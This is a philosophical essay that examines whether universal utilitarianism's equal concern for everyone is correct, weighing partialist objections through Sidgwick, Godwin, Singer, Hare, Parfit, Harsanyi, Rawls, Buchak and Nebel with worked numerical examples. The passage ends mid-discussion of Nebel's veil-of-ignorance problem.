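# Is universal utilitarianism the correct moral theory? Equal concern for everyone, and the objection that it begins from an unnatural abstraction

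## What universal utilitarianism says, and what its critics reject

Universal utilitarianism holds that the right act, among those open to a person, is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that equal amounts of well-being count equally whoever has them. This includes the well-being of strangers, people not yet born, and every animal that can feel pleasure or pain. A parent's own child gets no extra weight. Supporters think the theory follows from taking seriously the idea that everyone matters. Critics think it begins in the wrong place. People come to morality already attached to a mother, a few friends, a town or a cause, and the critics see no good reason to treat equal concern for all as the norm and those attachments as departures from it.

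The theory took its classic form in England. Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), based his "principle of utility" on the claim that pain and pleasure govern both what people do and what they ought to do. John Stuart Mill defended the view in 1861. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1907 edition), stated it more exactly and proposed the name "Universalistic Hedonism" to distinguish it from the egoist's doctrine that each person ought to seek his own happiness. All three took well-being to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain. Consequentialism is the wider family of theories that judge acts, rules or motives by the value of their results. Pettit, in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, dates it to the mid-twentieth century and describes it as a generalization of what Bentham and Mill had taught.

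### The claims inside the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person could accept some and reject others. Only five are needed to discuss the dispute over equal concern.

Utilitarianism's most basic claim is that results alone decide what is right. If someone has promised to repay a loan, a utilitarian thinks breaking the promise is wrong only because of the harm that follows. Deontologists, who hold that some kinds of act are wrong in themselves, reject this claim. Rule consequentialists accept it in part. They call an act right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, so an act can be right even though another would have done more good on that occasion.

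Utilitarians also hold that only well-being makes a result good or bad. They disagree about what well-being is (pleasant experience, satisfied desire, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge), but the dispute over equal concern does not depend on which view is right. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook sympathetic to the theory, tests the claim with the last sentient creature on Earth, a dying person who can set off a device that will destroy the planet and its remaining plants. Nobody is left to be harmed, so the utilitarian must call the act permissible, while adding that only a disturbingly callous person would want to do it. Those who find that answer inadequate add the value of nature to their theory. Egalitarians add equality, and may prefer a world where everyone lives 50 happy years to one where three quarters of people live to 70 and the rest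 die at 30, even though the average lifespan in the unequal world is 60 years.

The third claim is that well-being adds up across people. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of the same textbook, which Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, accepts the uncomfortable consequence that preventing enough mild headaches, perhaps an enormous number, would do more good than saving a life. The chapter points out that most people already accept such trades, since very low speed limits would save lives but hardly anyone wants them. Because the total counts, the size of the population matters too. Sidgwick saw that the quantity to maximize is the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, so a larger population can be better even if its average is somewhat lower.

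Adding up different people's utility requires a common unit, and critics have long doubted that there is one. A blogger's *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011) states the problem using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale that theorists build from one person's choices among gambles. The scale has no natural unit or zero, so it describes the same choices if all its numbers are multiplied by a positive constant or have any constant added to them. If Bob's ice cream scores 5 on his scale and Alice's sunset scores 12 on hers, dividing Alice's scale by ten reverses the comparison without changing anything about Alice. Utilitarians can answer that they are comparing how well lives go, which a scale of choices was never meant to measure, and that everyone makes rough comparisons of this kind when deciding who needs help most. But they still need to explain how to make the comparison, and Sidgwick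 conceded that the idea of a maximum would be "a mathematical absurdity" without quantities that can be measured against each other.

The next claim is equal weight, which gives universal utilitarianism its name and attracts its critics. Prioritarians reject it because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Egoists count only themselves. Partialists count everyone but give extra weight to themselves and the people close to them. Equal weight does not mean equal treatment. William Godwin's notorious example from 1793 is a fire in which one can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin chose the archbishop, even if the chambermaid was his own mother. The archbishop's well-being counts for no more than hers, but many other people's well-being depends on him.

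Last, on the traditional theory, anything short of the best available act is wrong. This is the part that utilitarians themselves most often soften. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at a still greater sacrifice. The strict version counts saving 999 as wrong, just like saving nobody, which seems to miss what matters. Satisficing utilitarians call an act right if it does enough good. Scalar utilitarians, the more popular group among leading defenders today, drop the sharp line between right and wrong and say only that the more good an act would do, the more reason there is to do it. Softening the demand leaves equal concern in place, so even on the scalar version a stranger's gain counts for exactly as much as a daughter's.

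Since nobody can foresee everything an act will lead to, the usual rule for choosing uses expected well-being. For each act *a*, take every outcome *s* that might follow, add up the well-being *u* of every affected being *i* in that outcome, multiply by the probability of the outcome, and sum:

EV(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × Σᵢ uᵢ(s)

Under universal utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the highest expected value. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (an expected 100) is therefore better than a 50% chance of saving 150 (an expected 75). The value of each possible outcome is the sum of every being's well-being, with each being counted once and given the same weight. Partialists disagree that everyone should get the same weight.

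### A child and two strangers

Suppose a parent can either give her own child 10 units of well-being or give two strangers 8 units each. These figures already include every side effect, such as the child's hurt at being passed over and the damage to the family's trust. Helping the strangers produces 16 units in total, rather than 10, so according to utilitarianism she should help them.

If the parent gives her child a weight *w*, she chooses the child when 10*w* is greater than 16, that is, when *w* is above 1.6. Below 1.6 she helps the strangers, and at 1.6 she has no preference. So a mild partialist who uses a weight of 1.5 agrees with the utilitarian here. One who uses a weight of 2 helps the child, but would help the strangers if there were a third, since 24 is more than 20.

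*Near-Utilitarian Alternatives* treats the choice of weight as the partialist's main difficulty, because any particular number looks arbitrary and partialists have not agreed on one. *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* (2010), by the philosopher Brad Hooker, illustrates how loose ordinary judgments are. He thinks one should benefit one's child or friend even when a stranger would gain somewhat more, but that it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life when one could give a stranger an extra decade. Since a decade is a little over five million minutes, these verdicts, taken as limits on a single multiplier, allow nearly anything between slightly more than 1 and five million. Hooker himself speaks of a large grey area with grey borders. Partiality may not work like a multiplier at all. Many partialists would say that a parent's duty to feed her child is not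 a heavily weighted entry in a sum, but they then have to explain why the duty gives way when the stakes for strangers become high enough.

This vagueness matters less in practice than in theory, and it does not obviously help the partialist. The same chapter argues that well-chosen donations often do hundreds of times more good for distant people than the money would do at home. If that is right, giving people at home a weight of 2 or even 20 changes little about where the money should go.

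### Reasons that everyone shares

Philosophers describe the parent's situation with a distinction between agent-neutral reasons, which give everyone the same aim, and agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains Thomas Nagel's version with a phone call. If the reason to call a friend is that the call would make *someone* happy, it equally supports calling a stranger who would be just as pleased. If the reason is that the call would make *my friend* happy, it is a reason for me and perhaps for nobody else. Derek Parfit applied the same contrast to theories, calling a theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

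In the example above, utilitarianism gives the parent, the strangers and any passer-by the same aim, to secure the 16 units. If each person should instead favour their own, the mother should try to secure the 10 units for her child while the strangers' parents should try to stop her, and both sides may be acting well. Agent-neutrality also applies to one's own conduct. A utilitarian who could prevent five murders only by committing one has no special reason to avoid committing murder herself, provided that the total really would be better. Philosophers dispute whether a theory that gives special weight to "my child" or "my act" can still be consequentialist. Some include agent-relative value in their account of good results, while others call only agent-neutral theories consequentialist.

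A moral view can be neutral without treating people as equals. Hooker imagines someone who judges moral rules by how well they serve the best songwriters. This person is not a songwriter and doesn't know any, so his reasoning makes no reference to himself, yet it hardly treats people as equals. Universal utilitarianism requires both neutrality and equal weight for everyone, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

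### Where impartiality applies

Impartiality means giving no one's good extra weight because of who they are or their relationship to the agent. Much of the dispute becomes clearer once we ask what is supposed to be impartial. Hooker distinguishes three levels at which impartiality can apply.

One kind of impartiality concerns how people apply rules. Suppose the rule is to reward people in proportion to their contribution. If Ivan keeps ranking strength above planning because he likes strong people, he applies the rule with bias, and almost everybody objects to that, including partialists. A rule that favours some people can still be applied impartially. For example, a person impartially follows the rule "when the benefits are about equal, help your own friends and family" if he is guided only by the distinctions it names.

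Equal concern could also guide daily choices. Someone who let it settle every decision would give away money until giving more would hurt her as much as it helped others. Hooker adds that she would give up both kidneys and her heart if that would save three people, and divert her employer's funds to Oxfam if she could get away with it. He regards this as absurd for private life, though he thinks the head of a world food programme should weigh everyone's welfare equally, within limits such as the bans on fraud and murder.

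The remaining level is the justification of rules, where one asks which rules would be best for everyone, counted equally. Those rules may well require parents to put their children first. Hooker defends a theory of this type, which lets him justify rules by equal concern for everyone and still accept partiality within families.

Defenders of universal utilitarianism treat it as a criterion of rightness, a statement of what makes an act right. As a decision procedure, a way of choosing what to do, they almost always recommend ordinary habits and rules rather than calculating totals. Sidgwick said that universal benevolence need not be the best motive if people do more good when they act from other motives. So a utilitarian may want parents to love their children without measuring the good it does. But the utilitarian still differs from Hooker. When the totals really are 10 and 16, Hooker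 can say that the mother who follows a good rule of parental care acts rightly. The utilitarian has to say that she did less good than she could have, even if she has exactly the character a parent should have.

### How one could settle such a dispute

No one can prove a moral theory from premises that every opponent must grant. Most philosophers instead use reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit one another. Many people find it plausible that equal amounts of well-being matter equally, and also that the mother may help her child, but the principle and the judgment conflict. One can give up the principle, use it only to justify rules, as Hooker does, or keep it and explain the judgment away, perhaps as a useful habit or a leftover of evolution.

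The method does not fix how much a judgment about a case should count against a principle, and people of different temperaments weigh them differently. Hooker proposes that if two theories fit our independently credible judgments about rules roughly equally well, and only one gives an impartial justification for those rules, that one is better. A partialist might accept this and still argue that partialism is the better theory because it fits those judgments more closely, since Hooker's proposal applies only when the fit is roughly equal.

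### What the critics are claiming

The objection that universal utilitarianism begins from an unnatural abstraction conflates three independent claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The psychological claim is that people do not come to care about others from a standpoint of equal concern. Slote notes in *Utilitarians are wrong, morality requires treating people unequally* (2025) that everyone cares more for family than for strangers, and that utilitarians admit how strongly their ideal goes against ordinary habits and feelings. Observing children, comparing cultures and studying evolution can provide evidence for or against the psychological claim, but this evidence cannot refute utilitarianism by itself. Sidgwick warned that an account of where moral feelings come from cannot by itself prove an ethical doctrine. For the same reason, it cannot disprove one. The critic needs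 a further premise that connects human nature to moral truth. James Griffin offered the premise that nobody can have a duty to do what lies outside normal human motivation, so moral norms are "cut to fit agents like us". This is a philosophical premise that experiments cannot establish.

Critics who make the arbitrariness claim say that nothing obliges us to start from the impartial standpoint. Assessing this claim requires argument about reasons, and discovering that infants are perfect utilitarians would not refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives it some support by denying that any one point of view is *the* impartial one. David Hume described a standpoint from which we expect everybody to share our moral verdicts, but an elitist could also take that standpoint and expect everybody to agree that the powerful deserve more. Hooker once argued that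 prioritarianism fails as a form of impartiality, but he withdrew the charge and now accepts that appeals to impartiality cannot by themselves settle which agent-neutral distinctions are fundamental. Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important from what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, but asks why that view should dominate when a person with her own life to live decides what to do. Utilitarians reply that starting from one's own family is at least as arbitrary, since everyone else has a family too.

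The ignorance claim concerns one way of arguing for equal weight. Some utilitarians ask what a person would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whom she will turn out to be, and give her an equal chance of being each person. Critics object that this treats ignorance as a kind of knowledge. A person who has no idea whether a coin is fair does not thereby know that heads has a probability of one half. A similar worry applies to Sidgwick, who defended Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one by saying it is reasonable to treat any one person in the same way as any other "if there be no reason apparent for ...". Failing to see a reason does not show that there is none, and a mother would say that she does see a reason to treat her own child differently. The ignorance claim depends on the theory of probability and evidence, not on facts about how people grow up. It is also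 narrower than the other two claims. Someone who thinks it evident, without any imagined lottery, that a stranger's pain matters as much as her own could concede the whole objection and remain a utilitarian.

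## The argument that everyone's good matters equally

Sidgwick based his utilitarianism on direct insight rather than an imagined lottery. He thought that anyone who reflected carefully could see that other people's good matters as much as one's own, just as one can see that adding equals to equals gives equals. He relied on insight because he found a flaw in Mill's argument for the theory. Mill reasoned that each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick objected that each person can desire his own happiness without anyone desiring the general happiness, just as ten hungry people can each want dinner without any of them wanting all ten to eat.

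### Sidgwick's two steps

To fill the hole, Sidgwick began with a single life. A prudent person may care less about next year's pleasure because it might never come, but she doesn't care less about it merely because it is later. She arrives at the idea of her good on the whole by putting together the goods of all the moments of her life, and no moment counts for more because of its date. Sidgwick then treated people as he had treated moments. Putting together the goods of every human or sentient being gives the idea of universal good, and he took two principles about it to be self-evident:

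1. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as she can bring it about, and not only at one part of it.

Together they imply what Sidgwick called the maxim of benevolence. Each person must regard anyone else's good as much as his own, except where it is smaller, or where he is less sure of it or less able to bring it about. These exceptions cover much of ordinary life. A mother usually knows what her own child needs and is there to provide it, so she will often do the most good by looking after that child. Sidgwick used this to explain why ordinary morality seems to ask for less than his maxim does. He also thought that a "plain man" would say at once that it is wrong to sacrifice someone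 else's greater happiness to his own, if nobody else gains. Perhaps he would, but that case only tests his view of selfishness. The same man might well say that he may help his daughter even if a stranger's daughter loses somewhat more than his own gains.

Sidgwick did not find other moral rules self-evident. He thought that "I ought to keep my promises", however true, needed a justification. The comparison is a little unfair, because he wrote exceptions into his maxim of benevolence but not into the rule about promises. W. D. Ross later described duties that hold other things being equal. On his account, having made a promise is always a reason to keep it, though a weightier reason can override it. In that form the duty to keep promises looks about as evident as benevolence, and so does a parent's duty to her child. Sidgwick admitted that, for someone who already accepts such rules, his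 reasoning shows only that benevolence is one moral axiom, not that it is "sole or supreme". To show that it is supreme, he argued separately that the other rules are vague, have exceptions and conflict with one another, so people need a higher principle to resolve these problems.

### From what matters to what to do

Nagel accepts Sidgwick's principle about importance but doubts his principle about aims. The first is about how people's good compares from the viewpoint of someone with no place of her own in the world, and the second is about what a particular person should do. Sidgwick can derive the second from the first only by assuming that a person's own position gives her no independent reasons. A mother can deny this assumption without contradicting herself by saying that her son is no more important than any other child but that she has more reason to look after him.

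Nagel had once tried to close the gap himself. According to *Reflections of a Moral Realist* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, his *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) purports to show by logic that each of us should care about everyone else's life as much as our own. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard summarizes the central claim as saying that when something is good for one person, his having it is good absolutely, not merely from his own point of view. Nagel argued that someone who denies this fails to see himself as merely one person among others who are equally real. He compared this to an imprudent person's failure to see himself as equally real at every stage of his life, which is close to Sidgwick's comparison between moments and people. But one can believe that other people are fully real and still think that their aims are theirs to pursue, just as a chess player can decline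 to help her opponent win without doubting that he is real.

A simpler argument appeals to pain. When I burn my hand, my reason to stop the pain seems to come from how it feels, and its being mine seems to add nothing. If so, anyone who could stop it would have a reason to. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examined several arguments like Nagel's against egoism, the view that only one's own good gives one reasons, and thought only this one had any force. It won't persuade a committed egoist, who will answer that he has only ever felt his own pain. But it makes it hard for anyone else to deny that a stranger's pain gives everyone some reason to help. It doesn't show that a mother has no additional reason to help when the pain is her son's.

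### Self-interest against benevolence

Sidgwick saw that an egoist could avoid the argument. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can reply that anyone else's equal happiness must be just as good. But the argument doesn't apply if he claims only that he ought to aim at his own happiness, and a utilitarian can then only point out how often kindness serves that aim. Sidgwick also asked why the egoist should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year, especially if Hume was right that the self is only a series of experiences. This question casts doubt on prudence but doesn't show that we ought to be benevolent, and Sidgwick did not press it.

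In his final chapter, Sidgwick partly agreed with the egoist. He wrote that common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental", and that he could not see how to prove it irrelevant to a person's ultimate aim. So he held both that it is reasonable to aim at everyone's good and that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. Nobody can always follow both principles unless serving everyone's good is also always best for oneself. We can't establish from experience that it is, although a God who rewarded benevolence would ensure it. *The sanctions of utilitarianism* recounts that Sidgwick ended the first edition of the book by admitting that if the conflict has no solution, "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos". Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

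G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), replied that even God could not remove the contradiction. If my happiness is the only good, then everyone's happiness cannot also be the only good, even in a world where the same acts served both. Moore is right that those claims conflict, but an egoist needn't make any claim about what is good. He can hold without contradiction that each person ought to aim at his own happiness, as each runner in a race ought to try to win. Sidgwick's difficulty was that he gave the same person two supreme aims. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to resolve it by tracing the appeal of egoism to evolution.

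Sidgwick's dualism recognizes reasons to promote one's own good and everyone's good, but no special reason to favor family or friends. If the fact that a life is mine can give me a special reason, perhaps the fact that a child is mine can too. Sidgwick would have to answer that prudence strikes him as self-evident and parental duty does not, but many parents would report the opposite.

### "What magic is there?"

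Godwin thought the burden of proof lay with the partialist. After concluding that he should save the archbishop from the fire rather than his own mother, he asked what magic there is in the pronoun "my" to overturn "the decisions of everlasting truth". In a later edition of *Of Justice*, the chapter containing the case, he replaced the chambermaid with a valet and added that if he were the valet himself, he ought to choose to die.

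Godwin expected readers to object that a son owes his father gratitude. He answered that a benefactor deserves esteem for his goodness, which is the same whomever he happened to help. If two people each rank their own benefactor above the other's, they cannot both be right. This argument works only if favouring someone means ranking him higher, but a son who pulls his father out of a fire needn't think his father the better man. Godwin did allow that, as long as society leaves the care of individuals to chance, it ordinarily makes sense for people to provide for their own relatives first, unless needs elsewhere are more urgent. According to Thomas's *William Godwin* (2019), he also conceded in the second edition that reasoning alone cannot move anyone to act, since people have to care about the outcome.

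The question about the pronoun is a good one to put to a selfish person, because someone who wants a larger share simply because he is himself has given no reason that anyone else could recognize. Sidgwick's principle of justice makes the same demand, requiring some difference in people's natures or circumstances before one may treat them differently. But a mother can meet that demand without using the word "my". Her rule that parents should put their own children first applies to every parent, and being a child's parent is a real circumstance. She and Godwin disagree about whether it is a good enough reason. Sidgwick's principle doesn't settle this because, as he admitted, it does little more than put the burden of proof on whoever treats people differently.

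### The child in the pond

Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) starts from a case that almost nobody disputes. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. If he wades in he will ruin his clothes, and nearly everyone thinks he must do it anyway. Singer drew a general principle from the case and applied it to poverty abroad. In the version he gave in 2009, the argument runs roughly as follows:

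1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By giving to aid agencies, you can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
4. So if you do not give to aid agencies, you are doing something wrong.

The pond example is meant to support premise 2. Singer argued that distance makes no difference in itself, since a death far away is no less bad, and that the man would not be excused if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. Premise 3 depends on what aid costs and whether it works. A review of Singer's work in The New York Review of Books cites estimates of $500 to $1,500 for treating conditions such as obstetric fistula and cleft palate. The reviewer guessed that the principle, taken literally, would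 require a household earning $123,600, the magazine's median subscriber income, to give away more than half of it. Many critics consider that too much to ask.

A partialist can accept the verdict about the pond. Suppose the child's life is worth 10,000 units of well-being and the clothes are worth 10. A man who gave his own interests a hundred times the weight of a stranger's would still wade in, because the clothes would count for only 1,000. So the case shows that strangers matter a great deal, but not that they matter equally. Whether premise 2 requires equal concern depends on how one reads "nearly as important". If it means important from an impartial point of view, it would be wrong for a mother to pay for her daughter's music lessons when the money could save a stranger's child. If she may count her daughter's interests for more, she can accept the premise and keep more of her money,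 though probably not as much as most people in rich countries keep now.

### Hare's argument from universal judgments

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare hoped to derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral language, without relying on Sidgwick's self-evident principles. Moral judgments are universalizable, which means that if I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must accept that anyone ought to do the same in exactly similar circumstances, including those in which I am in your place and have your wishes.

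Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) illustrates the next step with a bicycle. I want to move it so that I can park my car, and its owner would rather I left it alone. Hare thought that if I fully imagine being the owner, I acquire a wish, as strong as the owner's, about what should happen to me in that position. I then weigh that wish against my wish to park. If my wish to park has a strength of 5 and the owner's wish has a strength of 2, I can judge that I ought to move the bicycle. If moving it would also block a neighbour, whose objection has a strength of 4, I can't make that judgment, because the two objections have a combined strength of 6. Once I have done this for everyone affected, the only judgment I can universalize is the one that best satisfies all their preferences together. This is utilitarianism, with satisfied preferences as the measure of well-being.

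According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most moral philosophers doubt that a formal requirement can yield so demanding a theory. A racist, for example, can believe that the well-being of one race matters less and apply this to everyone, including himself if he should turn out to belong to that race. His view is vile, but it is consistent. Hare could reply that hardly any racist would keep this view if he really imagined himself as a victim. That is probably true, but passing that test takes more than consistency. Few moral judgments would pass if they had to be acceptable from every position one might occupy, since a convicted thief may not endorse even a fair sentence.

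Hare avoided giving the thief a veto by adding up preferences, so that his wish to go free counts but can be outweighed. But then the argument depends on the adding up, and someone who doesn't already accept equal weight can ask why she has to treat other people's preferences as if they were her own before she makes a moral judgment. The mother has no trouble with universalizability itself, since she is willing for every parent to put their own children first, even when her child loses by it.

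### Raising concern for strangers

Chappell argues that utilitarians should want people to care more about everyone else, rather than less about their families. He observes that the better we know someone, the more we tend to care about them and the more reasons we see to wish them well. Those reasons seem to lie in the person, in her humour or her hopes or how much she can suffer, and they were there before we met her. So our indifference to strangers is best explained as a kind of ignorance. We can't know everyone well, but we can know that a stranger would matter to us if we knew her well, and let that guide our most important choices.

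This is a good answer to the complaint that utilitarianism is cold, but it doesn't change the choice between a child and two strangers. If the mother gives everyone a weight of 1, the strangers' 16 units outweigh her child's 10. If she loves everyone twice as much and gives them all a weight of 2, the strangers still come out ahead, 32 to 20. The partialist wants to keep the child's priority, which disappears whether the mother raises her concern for strangers to match her concern for her child or lowers her concern for her child to match her concern for strangers.

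It is also doubtful that knowledge explains all of a parent's concern. A nursery teacher may know a quiet four-year-old better than his busy father does, and see more clearly what is delightful about him, yet most people would expect the father to make sacrifices for the boy that they wouldn't expect of the teacher. Chappell can say that there is no further reason for the father's extra concern, or only a practical one. But he needs a separate argument for that, because the fact that we care more about people as we get to know them is equally compatible with both the person and the relationship giving us reasons to care.

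### Two parents who both do their best

Parfit (1984) took a different approach in *Reasons and Persons*, arguing that partial morality can defeat itself. Suppose two parents, Anna and Ben, can each give either 3 units of well-being to their own child or 5 to the other's. They can't communicate, and neither can affect what the other does.

| | Ben gives 3 to his own child | Ben gives 5 to Anna's child |
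|---|---|---|
| **Anna gives 3 to her own child** | Anna's child 3, Ben's child 3 | Anna's child 8, Ben's child 0 |
| **Anna gives 5 to Ben's child** | Anna's child 0, Ben's child 8 | Anna's child 5, Ben's child 5 |

Whatever Ben does, Anna's child is 3 units better off if she keeps her gift at home. The same is true for Ben. So if each does the best they can for their own child, both children get 3, when both could have had 5. Two utilitarian parents would each choose the larger benefit, giving the other's child 5 instead of their own child 3, so both children would be better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interest both do worse than if they had cooperated. Parfit thought the result more damaging to a morality than to a theory of self-interest, because people are supposed to be able to follow a morality together.

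Anna and Ben's case supports cooperation. If they could talk, they should promise to give each other's child the 5, and keep the promise. Many parents in their position would have good reason to want a rule, a tax or a shared sense of duty that gets everyone to contribute. Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising so that parents in such cases ought to do what is better for all their children when enough others will do the same.

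This doesn't show that Anna is wrong to care more about her own child. The outcome with 3 units each fails by her own partial aim, since she wants her child to have 5 and he gets 3. A partialist can therefore welcome Parfit's revision as a better way to look after one's own.

The argument also works only if both parents have something to offer. Suppose that only Anna can give anything, and she must choose between giving 3 to her own child and 5 to Ben's. If she gives her child the 3, he is as well off as she could have made him, so her aim is not self-defeating. Equal concern would still require her to give Ben's child the 5. A well-off parent deciding whether to send money to a family abroad is usually in Anna's position, because that family cannot return the favour.

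## The argument from choosing without knowing who you are

Hare needed to add up different people's preferences, and critics asked why anyone should add them. The economist John Harsanyi offered an answer in two short papers from 1953 and 1955. He took the standard theory of how a rational person chooses between gambles and applied it to choices between societies. At the time, most welfare economists studied only choices with known results, and *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) presents Harsanyi as a lone exception. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) think his work may be the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century, and suspect that the mathematics has kept philosophers away from it.

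For example, a government might have to choose between two policies for a society of three people. Policy P gives two of them 9 units of utility each and the third 0. Policy Q gives each of them 5.

### Measuring utility with gambles

The units come from a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It scores the best life a person might have as 10 and the worst as 0. To score a life in between, we find the probability *p* at which she has no preference between that life for certain and a gamble that gives her the best life with probability *p* and the worst life otherwise. If *p* is 0.5, the life gets a 5, and if *p* is 0.9, it gets a 9. Each person gets a 5 under policy Q, so she has no preference between her life there and an even chance of the best or the worst. To compare the three people's numbers, we assume for now that the best life is equally good for all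 of them and the worst equally bad.

The method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** She can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she still prefers it after we mix the same chance of some third gamble into both.
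- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

Such a person values every gamble at its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. For example, a coin flip might give her either a life worth 9 or a life worth 5. The life worth 9 is as good to her as a 90% chance of the best life, and the life worth 5 is as good to her as a 50% chance of it. The flip is therefore as good to her as a 70% chance of the best life, so its utility is 7, the average of 9 and 5.

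### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's 1953 paper contains a sketch of what economists now call the impartial observer theorem. He proposed that a moral judgment about societies is the preference a person would have if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them. When this observer imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes and character as well as her circumstances, and so ranks Ann's possible lives as Ann does. If she also meets the four conditions, she values a society of *n* people at its average utility:

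V = (1/n) × Σᵢ uᵢ

Policy P is worth (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6 to her and policy Q is worth 5, so she chooses P. A utilitarian makes the same choice, because P also has the higher total, 18 to 15. The average and the total always rank policies the same way when the number of people is fixed, which is the only case Harsanyi's theorems cover.

Harsanyi thought that equal weight for everyone followed from rationality alone. In a passage from 1955 quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he wrote that rational impersonal preferences must follow the arithmetical mean of everyone's utilities, "without any additional ethical postulates". But he had already assumed equal weight by giving the observer an equal chance of being each person. If the observer had a one-half chance of being the third person and a one-quarter chance of being each of the others, P would be worth 4.5 to her and she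 would choose Q. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, openly accepts equal chances as a way of representing the moral idea that everyone's interests count the same. She doesn't claim that someone who knows nothing about herself would have to believe her chances were equal.

The observer also has to decide how good Ann's best life is compared with anyone else's. As with Bob's ice cream and Alice's sunset, she can't work this out from choices between gambles, so the example had to assume that the end points match.

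### Rawls, Buchak and caution

Someone behind the veil might choose Q because she dreads the one-in-three chance of the worst life. Harsanyi can answer that the numbers already reflect her dread. If she is terrified of the worst life, she will want a very high chance of the best one before she gambles a middling life for it, so the middling life gets a high number. If she still chooses Q given these numbers, she must be doing something other than averaging them.

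John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), argued that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities and should choose the option whose worst result is best, a rule called maximin. The worst result is 0 under P and 5 under Q, so a chooser who follows maximin picks Q. She would still pick Q if P gave 10 to the first two people and 4.9 to the third. This example simplifies Rawls's view, in which people choose how to distribute goods such as income and opportunity, with basic liberties already secure. He defended maximin only for the circumstances of the veil. In ordinary life it would be a poor rule. Buchak describes a woman who gives up many good things by never driving, for fear of an accident, and most of us would think her unreasonable.

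Buchak's own rule is less extreme. Under policy P, the chooser is sure of at least 0 and has a two-thirds chance of getting 9 more. Someone who maximizes expected utility multiplies the 9 by 2/3 and values P at 6. Buchak thinks that a rational person may care proportionately less about benefits she has only some chance of getting, and in her main illustration she squares the probability. The 9 is then multiplied by 4/9, so P is worth 4. Q is worth 5, because everyone is sure to get 5, so the chooser picks Q. The rule is equivalent to giving the worst of the three positions a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9. If Q gave each person only 3, a chooser following this rule would pick P, while Rawls would still pick Q.

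Buchak thinks reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, so she has to explain why the chooser should be cautious. She imagines an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which may be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonizing, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. You might gamble on heat for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should use ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. A chooser behind the veil doesn't know her own attitude either, so Buchak gives her the most cautious reasonable one. In the resulting theory, everyone counts, but people who are worse off than others count for more.

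The choice between P and Q depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be, which is hard to say. If the chooser raised probabilities to the power of 1.4 instead of squaring them, P would be worth about 5.1 and she would pick it.

### When nobody knows how a policy will turn out

Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, found a more serious problem, which appears when policies have uncertain results. He considers two people, Cat and Dan, and a chance event with two equally likely results, which can be the toss of a coin. Three of his policies give them the following amounts:

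| Policy | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 30 |
| **E** | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 30 |
| **F** | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 |

Squaring the probabilities gives a weight of 3/4 to the worse of two equally likely positions and 1/4 to the better. By this measure, C gives a better distribution than F however the coin lands. C is worth 32 on heads and (3/4 × 24) + (1/4 × 56) = 32 on tails, while F is worth 31 either way. But a chooser behind the veil knows neither who she is nor how the coin will land, so she faces four equally likely positions, with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst to best. She values C at 30 and F at 31, so she chooses F, even though she can work out in advance that C is certain to give the better distribution.

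She also chooses F over E, and here she goes against everyone's wishes. If Cat and Dan are as cautious as she is, each values E at 32 and F at 31.

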